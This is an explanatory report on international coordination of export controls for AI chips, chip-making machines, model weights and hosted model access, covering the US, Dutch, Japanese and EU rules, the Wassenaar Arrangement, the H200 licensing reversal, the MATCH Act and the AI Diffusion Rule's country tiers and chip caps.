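# International coordination on AI access and export controls among leading economies

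## What AI export controls restrict, and who decides

An export control is a law that forbids people and companies to send listed goods, software or technology abroad without their government's permission. Most such laws concern dual-use items, which have civil as well as military uses: nuclear components, toxins, missile technology, advanced electronics. AI became a main target in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of high-performance chips and chip-making machines to China. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, explained the aim a year later. The United States was a couple of years ahead of China, she said in remarks that appear in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, and "No way are we going to let them catch up." (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

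A US company that wants to ship Nvidia's H200 AI chip to a customer in China needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports of dual-use items. Officials used to start from a presumption of denial, but under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now review each application case by case.

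The central question in AI export controls is who outside the country that builds an advanced AI system may use it, and who decides. For several years, governments asked this mostly about China. It became an issue among allies in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a US company, to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Within days, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Évian, France. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, their talks moved from broad principles to who should get the most powerful models and who decides which countries and companies deserve trust.

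### Four things a government can restrict

A government can restrict access to AI at four points in the supply chain: the machines that make AI chips, the chips themselves, the weights of models trained on them, and hosted access to those models.

Chip-making machines are the easiest controlled goods for customs officers to monitor, because they are large and few companies build them. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. It delivered 48 of them in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists the six largest suppliers of chip-making equipment by revenue as ASML, the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron and Advantest.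 Buyers depend on the suppliers for servicing long after delivery, so a government that failed to block a sale can still restrict repairs. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites experts who expect that China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without this servicing.

Chip exports are harder to stop, even though the supply starts in very few places. US companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips, and Taiwan produces almost all of the world's high-end chips, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan adds Huawei and chip titan SMIC to export blacklist* notes. But chips are small and sell in large numbers, and they may end up with a company other than the one that ordered them. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan bans chip exports to Huawei, SMIC* reports that the Chinese technology company Huawei used shell companies to get the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make two million banned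 chiplets, which are components of AI processors.

An exporter also can't rely on the shipping destination alone to tell whether it needs a licence, since a Chinese company can buy chips for a data centre in a third country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear that an exporter needs a licence whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or certain other countries, wherever the buyer operates. Exporters may have shipped hundreds of thousands of chips without the required licence in roughly the year before BIS issued the guidance. This figure is uncertain because it comes from one person in the supply chain who spoke to Reuters, whose report Quartz (2026) relayed.

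Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, they make up the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A copy can travel over the internet or on a drive, so a control on weights depends on how well the AI company that trained the model guards the file. The US government included such a control in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. National borders hardly limit the spread of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading open-weight model in May 2024, and licensing offices cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

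Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic typically run their strongest models on servers in the United States, so, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* stresses, a foreign customer gets the capability without possessing the technology. Only prompts and answers cross the border. The provider has to enforce any restrictions, and it can shut off the whole service. Blocking only foreign users is much harder. Anthropic could not do so at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

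Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which involves sending the model a very large number of questions and training another model on its answers. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models this way.

US law has not settled whether hosted access is an export. Companies have relied on three BIS advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access. The June 2026 order was based on the assumption that BIS already had this authority.

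### Who can grant or refuse a licence

BIS has far broader powers than its counterparts in allied countries. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), it can require a licence for a type of item, a named buyer (through its Entity List), a particular use, or the help that US citizens and companies give to a foreign project. Its foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The December 2024 version covers foreign chip-making equipment that contains any US-origin chip, and a chip counts as US-origin if its manufacturer used US machines. CSIS reads this definition as covering effectively every chip in the world.

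BIS can also act on one company at a time by sending an is-informed letter, a private written notice that the recipient now needs a licence for a given export. The law firm Miller & Chevalier observes that BIS has sent more of these letters in recent years, and their attraction is that they are faster than drafting and publishing a rule. Nvidia learned from such a letter in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that the stated worry was that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

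Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip company in California shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to India. According to BIS, such cases mostly arise in employment. The definition excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which is one reason lawyers doubt that it applies to a person who only types questions into a hosted model.

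The allies that make the machines and the chips have narrower powers. CSIS compared them in early 2025. With Taiwan's later action added, the comparison comes out like this:

| Government | Can it list new items on its own? | Can it require licences for named buyers? | Can it control goods made abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, on broad security and foreign-policy grounds | Yes |
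| Netherlands | Yes, under an EU provision | No, only through sanctions | Nothing comparable to the US rule |
| Japan | Yes | Only over weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Nothing comparable |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, more narrowly than the US | Nothing comparable |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes; Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC since June 2025 | Nothing comparable |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

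Governments with similar legal powers can use them quite differently. A Dutch exporter of listed chip-making equipment applies to customs for a licence, and the trade minister is responsible for the decision, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023). The requirement covers every destination outside the EU. The government decides case by case and says in Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) that the measure is not an export ban. US officials, by contrast, have generally applied a presumption of denial to sales of controlled chips to China, though the H200 rule is a recent exception. The two systems also overlap. Until September 2024, ASML needed US licences for some of its machines because US controls covered them and Dutch controls did not, according to The Jordan Times' *Dutch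 match US export curbs on semiconductor machines*.

In Japan, the economy ministry issues licences under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, as the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune describes. The act dates from 1949, and the government used it in 2023 to require licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment without passing a new statute. Besides its export controls, South Korea has a law protecting industrial technology, which it has used many times to stop companies from transferring know-how to mainland China. Taiwan's International Trade Administration keeps a list of foreign entities to which local companies may not ship high-tech goods without a permit. It added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, CNN (2025) reported. Months earlier, CSIS had found that no ally had publicly taken such a step against Chinese AI and chip companies.

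In the European Union, a 2021 regulation contains a common list of dual-use items that all 27 member states must control, but each state decides on its own licences. In 2024 they authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the common list without new legislation. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records six such updates between September 2021 and December 2025, which followed what member states had already agreed or committed to in international regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. A member state can control other items on its own, on grounds of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power for its chip-making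 equipment and did not have to consult the other 26 states first.

China's export control laws, which its commerce ministry administers, resemble the American ones more closely than those of any US ally do. The Export Control Law of 2020 lets Beijing require a licence for almost any unlisted item whose use might endanger national security or interests, terms the law leaves largely undefined. An October 2024 regulation added an equivalent of the US Entity List. China also has goods worth withholding, and in 2023 it imposed export controls on gallium, germanium and graphite products.

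Neither the G7 nor the G20, a wider forum that includes China and India, can grant or refuse an export licence, or oblige a member to do so. The G7's main work on AI, the 2023 Hiroshima process, produced a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct. National ministries still have to turn any promises leaders make at summits into rules.

US AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also decide who gets access, because they own the models and choose their customers where no government order applies. They know what a new model can do before any government does, which gives them a large say in which models officials regard as dangerous. Al Majalla points out that they have a commercial interest in that judgment, because big companies can afford tests and audits more easily than small ones.

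### Why governments coordinate, and why it is hard

A control that one country adopts alone fails if buyers can go to another supplier. After the October 2022 rules, a US official conceded to Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". For example, US toolmakers are not allowed to service advanced equipment in certain Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. China keeps its machines running and US companies lose the work. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, in which the Foundation for American Innovation advocates tighter allied controls, calls this outcome the "worst of both worlds", which seems a fair description in the case of servicing.

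Companies can get around an export control even when no rival supplier exists. When Japan tightened licensing in 2019 for certain chemicals bound for South Korea, Japanese companies legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. The EU has the same weakness inside its own market. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) gives the example of a Spanish exporter who may not ship a product out of the EU from Spain, but may sell it to a customer in a member state that has no such control. That customer can then legally re-export it.

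Governments first have to agree on which AI models to control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) separates two approaches. One restricts a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary could already do with other models, so controls are rare and a comparable foreign model removes the reason for them. The other restricts any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Hoefer takes this broader approach seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and proof of novelty may come too late. However, it would cover nearly every frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached). Allies that start from different approaches will disagree about which models to withhold before they discuss whom to trust with them.

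Cost also divides them. China took 41% of ASML's machines by number in 2024 and 33% in 2025, while the United States took 12%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. ASML expects China's share of its revenue to drop to about 20% in 2026, partly because of US restrictions. US toolmakers also sell heavily in China, so the policy costs American companies money too, but Washington chose it and asked the Dutch to follow.

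Critics also argue that controls push China to build its own chip-making equipment, so that foreign suppliers lose the market permanently. CSIS is sceptical of the simple version of that claim. Beijing set targets for replacing foreign equipment in 2015, before the US controls began in 2018, and Chinese companies still supplied only about a tenth of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023 (15% by another estimate). But CSIS accepts that the controls strengthened China's wish to do without foreign suppliers.

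A small supplier country also faces pressure from both sides. Allies ask it to match controls based on their own assessment of the risk, and the target country threatens to retaliate. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that Dutch alignment with Washington "will not be without consequences". The European Commission argues that member states would bargain better together, though they would have to give up some national discretion over licences.

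Hosted models also create dependence on the United States. Once Washington can decide which allies' hospitals, banks or cyber-defence agencies may use the strongest models, and on what terms, it can pressure countries it is not trying to contain. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, asked for wider access to one of the restricted Anthropic models, arguing that Europe needed it to defend critical infrastructure. Al Majalla compares the US dilemma to the one over chips: a total ban protects the technology for a while but gives allies a reason to look for substitutes, and open access helps US companies keep their lead but makes it more likely that someone Washington distrusts gets the capability.

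## How supplier countries align controls on chips and chip-making machines

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a standing forum for governments that want to align their export controls. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each then requires export licences for those goods under its own law. The main controls on AI chips and chip-making machines developed outside this forum, through US rules and parallel measures in the Netherlands and Japan.

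### The Wassenaar Arrangement and Russia's veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, a committee of 17 Western and allied countries that kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. After the Soviet collapse, governments wanted to give Russia access to the world market in high technology, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group. COCOM's members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995, with Russia as a founding member.

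The arrangement has 42 members, which take all decisions by consensus, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). A member proposes a new control, with technical parameters that define which products it covers. Members' experts negotiate the wording, and the annual plenary meeting adopts it if no member objects. Each government then adds the control to its own list and decides for itself whether to grant each licence. Members report some refusals to one another, but a refusal by one country doesn't stop another from selling the same product.

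National governments decide whether to license exports of items on the Wassenaar list. ASML's EUV machines, for example, are on the list, so exporting them requires a Dutch licence. The Dutch government let ASML's licence for a Chinese customer lapse in 2019, after US pressure, and the company has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

The consensus rule lets Russia block any new entry. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms and export controls, Russia has vetoed several proposed additions, though members still managed incremental updates. Russia has an obvious motive, because Western governments have restricted technology sales to it since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and would also withhold any item added to the list.

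The other members can't easily remove Russia. According to an analysis summarised in WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, Russia would neither vote for its own removal nor leave, because membership lets it veto proposals that could harm its interests. Russia has also held up the admission of new members, including Montenegro, whose government says it has met all the conditions.

CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* discusses a coalition of the Wassenaar Arrangement's existing members without Russia. This coalition would end the Russian veto, but its members would still have to agree on the purpose of the controls. Wassenaar's founding text states that the arrangement is not directed against any state, whereas the US chip controls openly target China. Taiwan, a major chip producer, is not a Wassenaar member.

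Governments have mostly taken the simpler course of adopting the blocked controls themselves. According to SIPRI, a growing number of states and the EU have done so. Export lawyers call these controls plurilateral, meaning that some like-minded countries adopt them in parallel, without a treaty or a wider consensus.

### The US rules of 2022 and the Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023

The United States acted first and then sought partners. On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, products containing them, and the equipment and parts needed to make them. It also restricted how US citizens, residents and companies ("US persons") may support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved are foreign.

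The controls on equipment followed from those on chips. BIS explains in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that the ability to make advanced chips would give China another way to get them. It cited concerns about military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance.

BIS set its equipment controls according to the chips a plant makes. For processors, the controls started at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, roughly what leading chipmakers had put into production in the mid-2010s. The two main kinds of memory chip had separate thresholds.

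Under these rules, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lost sales to advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could go on selling wherever their own governments allowed it. US officials negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments over the following months, and the three governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published no text. The Netherlands and Japan then each wrote a rule under their own law and in their own technical terms.

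Japan's licence requirement for 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023. The Dutch requirement followed in September, covering ASML's newer immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the most capable lithography machines after EUV, along with some equipment for depositing thin layers of material on silicon. Neither government named China. The Japanese rule applies to all destinations but makes licensing easier for 42 countries and territories, not including China.

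The Dutch list left out two older immersion DUV models that Washington also wanted to keep from advanced Chinese plants. Under the *de minimis* rule, foreign goods are normally exempt from US export controls if American parts make up only a small share of their value. In an October 2023 rule on chip-making equipment, BIS set the permitted share at zero for these machines, unless the country they came from had its own control on them. The Dutch government adopted such a control in September 2024 and took over the licensing.

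A companion rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), closed a loophole in the chip controls. The 2022 thresholds covered only chips with both high computing power and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower links for China. BIS dropped the link-speed test and based the controls on computing power, including computing power per unit of chip area.

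### Pressure and exemptions

By 2024 the US wanted its allies to tighten their controls further, and US officials raised the possibility of applying the foreign direct product rule to equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. This would have required US licenses for Dutch and Japanese exports of this equipment to China, even if neither government agreed.

BIS issued the new version of the rule in December 2024, together with controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The rule exempted equipment from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A toolmaker in one of those five places therefore needs a US licence for a sale that a Dutch competitor can make with a Dutch licence. The exemption spared the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose cooperation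 mattered most, and BIS can withdraw it by amending its own regulations.

Three months earlier, BIS had also given allies an incentive to adopt matching controls. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added controls on several semiconductor, quantum-computing and metal 3D-printing items, and created an exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which lets US exporters ship a listed item without a licence to a country that has adopted an equivalent control on that item. Under the regulation, BIS's *Implemented Export Control (IEC)*, the exception also covers trade among the eligible countries. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes this approach as plurilateral.

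Eligibility depends on the item, so a country may qualify for one technology and not for another. Countries also qualify at different times. For metal 3D printers, BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists Italy and the United Kingdom as eligible from 6 September 2024, the day the rule came out, Finland from 17 September, Norway from 1 November and the Netherlands from 2 December.

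Licence exception IEC gives allied governments a reason to copy US controls, because their companies can then get American goods with less paperwork. It works best where governments already agree. When BIS launched the exception, it said several like-minded countries had already announced or introduced their own controls on quantum and chip-making technology. The exception gives governments much less reason to restrict the chip-making machines they disagree about, because the Netherlands, for example, would lose far more in exports by stopping ASML's sales to China than it could gain from the exception.

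### What the three governments control

All three governments restrict the machines that matter most for making advanced chips. They differ most over what happens to a machine after its sale, but also over particular companies and foreign-made goods.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Tools for making advanced chips, plus a wider range when the buyer is a listed company or an advanced plant | EUV and immersion DUV lithography, some deposition tools and, since 2025, some measuring and inspection tools | 23 types, including cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and inspection tools |
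| Destinations | Mainly China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Every country outside the EU | All, with easier licensing for favoured destinations |
| Servicing tools in advanced Chinese plants | Prohibited for US companies | Allowed | Allowed |

Servicing matters so much because the controls came late. China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands, and they need constant servicing by ASML, according to the *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, which campaigns for tighter allied controls. A ban on new sales doesn't affect those machines. According to ChinaTalk, the Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies service even equipment that they would no longer let them sell.

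Another problem is Washington's reliance on lists of named companies. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts says in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that Beijing gets around them with front companies. A country-wide ban on a type of machine would avoid that weakness, but it would also hit Chinese factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and these factories are among the toolmakers' large customers.

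### What the controls have achieved

China's purchases of chip-making equipment rose after the controls began. In October 2025 the US House of Representatives' select committee on China reported that Chinese customers had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest foreign suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That was about 39% of the suppliers' combined sales, and most of the purchases were legal. The figure includes tools for making older kinds of chip, which the controls allow, and some customers were probably stockpiling before the next round of restrictions. Even so, the scale of the purchases suggests that the three governments had not cut China off from foreign equipment.

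Chinese plants also got more out of the permitted machines than regulators had hoped. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose processor SMIC had made with DUV machines on a 7-nanometre process, two steps beyond the US threshold. The controls still made advanced production slower and more expensive, because without EUV a plant has to expose each layer several times, which also spoils more chips.

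Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers for the research group Epoch AI in 2025 and found around 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The catalogue covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their systems. Because these shares are based on where the machines are located, China's share also excludes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

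Renting has become a major route to banned chips. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow into China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens told the outlet that the training may have happened in data centres outside China.

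Estimates of outright smuggling vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Reuters figure for unlicensed exports includes chips for Chinese-owned data centres in third countries, so it measures something different and adding the two together would be misleading.

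When BIS restricted rentals to Chinese customers in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, Technopolis News reported. These forecast lost sales are an indirect measure of the gap in controls, and they include business that was legal at the time. But even the lower figure is more than China spent on equipment from the five big toolmakers in 2024, which suggests that offshore computing had become at least as important a gap as chip-making machines.

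Lawmakers are also still examining how well officials enforced the older rules. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have requested records on a Singapore diversion investigation involving Nvidia to find out whether officials mishandled it.

### The US reversals on H20 and H200 chips

The United States has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times while asking allies to keep their own controls in place. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, with performance just under the October 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell the H20 there, which stopped sales. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from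 buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The rule that followed in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under limits on both memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The new TPP limit is 21,000, and the H200 scores about 15,800. The October 2023 rules had controlled chips scoring 4,800 or more.

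An exporter has to meet several conditions before BIS will consider an application:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China may not delay US orders or take up factory capacity that US customers need for similar or better chips.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from every shipment.
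- The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the exporter has to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations outside China. As Technopolis News explains, routing the chips through the United States let the government collect a 25% tariff on them.

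The conditions protect American customers and American revenue, and none requires an ally's consent. BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments, as the law allowed. The rule weakened Washington's position with its partners. A Dutch government under pressure to give up sales of machines that might one day make AI chips could reply that the United States was selling China the chips themselves and taking a share of the revenue.

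Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China at first. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Yet Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which had set up its own import licensing.

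James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under those import licences went to the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese chips had meanwhile taken over much of China's market.

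Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November 2026, ten months after the rule was published, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had ended.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The newest US rule, which took effect two days after Kress's announcement, covers remote access to chips in third countries. BIS had previously controlled such access only in part. BIS (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. It also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a regulation that BIS issues and enforces.

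Under the rule, anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Developers use far more than that to train a frontier model.

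BIS anticipated some ways around the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive may need a licence at that point, and American chips remain subject to the control when built into foreign equipment. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

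The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying US-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including that rule's control category for model weights. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide, including to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with US technology.

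The law on chip-making machines has changed less. The US equipment controls of 2022 to 2024 and the Dutch and Japanese licence requirements remain the basis of allied policy, and US companies still face tighter limits on servicing. The United States has unilaterally extended its chip controls to data centres around the world, but it still depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments to control much of what happens to lithography machines in China.

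### The MATCH Act and the argument over Chinese substitution

Members of Congress from both parties want to end that dependence. The MATCH Act, which has versions in both chambers, would require officials to identify the equipment that China can't easily replace. The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) gives them 60 days to do this. Allied governments would then have 150 days to match US controls. If they didn't, the United States would apply restrictions to their companies.

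The MATCH Act would cover immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, including spare parts. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The bill's sponsors argue that US toolmakers already bear such losses and that their competitors should too. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, also argues that the bill would help diplomacy because a deadline would give negotiators leverage.

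The deadline has mostly hardened opposition in the Netherlands. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reported on 27 November that the government was resisting the measure. Dutch members of parliament had backed the government days earlier, and some called for European protection for companies like ASML, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes. The government objects to US jurisdiction over Dutch exports and wants each country to decide on its own controls, which leaves room for the Netherlands to tighten its controls voluntarily.

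CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the idea that Washington can align allied control systems in this way "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". A practical reason for doubt is that the Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023 resulted from negotiation, whereas the bill threatens the governments whose officials would have to enforce stricter ones.

ASML makes the familiar objection that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment. A Chinese plant that can buy and maintain ASML machines has little reason to risk production on an untested local alternative. If a blockade cuts it off, the plant becomes the local toolmaker's first serious customer, and the toolmaker learns from each machine it installs.

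The usual reply is that Beijing chose self-sufficiency before the controls began. BIS made the same point in its December 2024 rule, citing decades of efforts by Chinese leaders to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry. The H200 episode partly supports this reply. Beijing turned away most of the chips when it could have had them, so loosening the controls did not win the market back for Nvidia. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing preferred to create demand for its own industry.

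But the same episode fits ASML's warning, since Chinese chip designers had gained customers while Nvidia could sell only weakened products. Both sides can be right if the controls sped up a policy that China would have pursued anyway. How long a ban hurts then depends on how quickly China can replace the banned product. Chinese companies already sell AI chips that domestic customers will accept, but Chinese plants still buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of foreign tools a year, so a ban on tools would probably hurt for longer. The House draft is meant to lengthen the replacement time by also denying Chinese toolmakers the American and allied components they build into their own machines.

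The bill's supporters plan to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. In late November, negotiators were still working on the text.

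## Sorting countries into tiers and supply partnerships

US chip controls began by barring sales to listed countries. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also governed how much other countries could buy. It is the most complete published plan for rationing AI by country. The Trump administration dropped it four months later, before companies had to comply, and turned to sales deals and supply partnerships.

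### Three tiers of countries

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips working together for months. BIS reasoned that it could influence who trained such models by controlling where large clusters of chips went, without restricting smaller orders. It therefore required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, then added exemptions and limits according to the buyer's country.

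| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners | No licence for local companies that certify compliance | No licence if the recipient takes set security measures |
| Middle | About 120 countries | Licences up to a national cap, and more for approved companies | Presumption of denial |
| Bottom | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

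The 18 partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. BIS said it had picked partners whose governments already worked to prevent diversion and whose companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* estimates that 120 countries were in the middle tier.

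A buyer could not move up a tier by building in a higher-tier country. An Indian company with a data centre in Germany still counted as Indian, because the exemption covered only companies with their headquarters and ultimate parent in top-tier countries. Buyers that did qualify had to certify that, unless BIS agreed, they would not rent customers from the other tiers enough computing power to train one of the largest models.

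### The country cap in chips

Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The technical notes to the US chip controls define TPP like this:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per operation)

Chip makers usually count one multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the first two terms together equal the speed on the data sheet. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The conversion is then:

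989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

Using 8-bit operations gives almost the same score, because the H100 performs about twice as many of them. Newer chips score higher, so a country that bought them would have reached its cap with fewer chips. The same conversion makes the rule's other limits easier to compare:

| Limit | TPP | H100 chips (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
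| One buyer's small orders in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders needed only a notice to BIS. Larger ones needed a licence, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached its cap and refuse afterwards.

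BIS called the approved companies in the table national validated end users. A data-centre owner from any country outside the bottom tier could apply for this status, provided it accepted security requirements and a review by several US agencies. Once it was approved, its chips did not count towards the country cap. BIS set the company limits about a year, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to require.

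Companies from the top tier could apply for a single authorisation covering data centres almost anywhere in the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in one middle-tier country, more than the default cap on combined purchases by all buyers there who needed individual licences.

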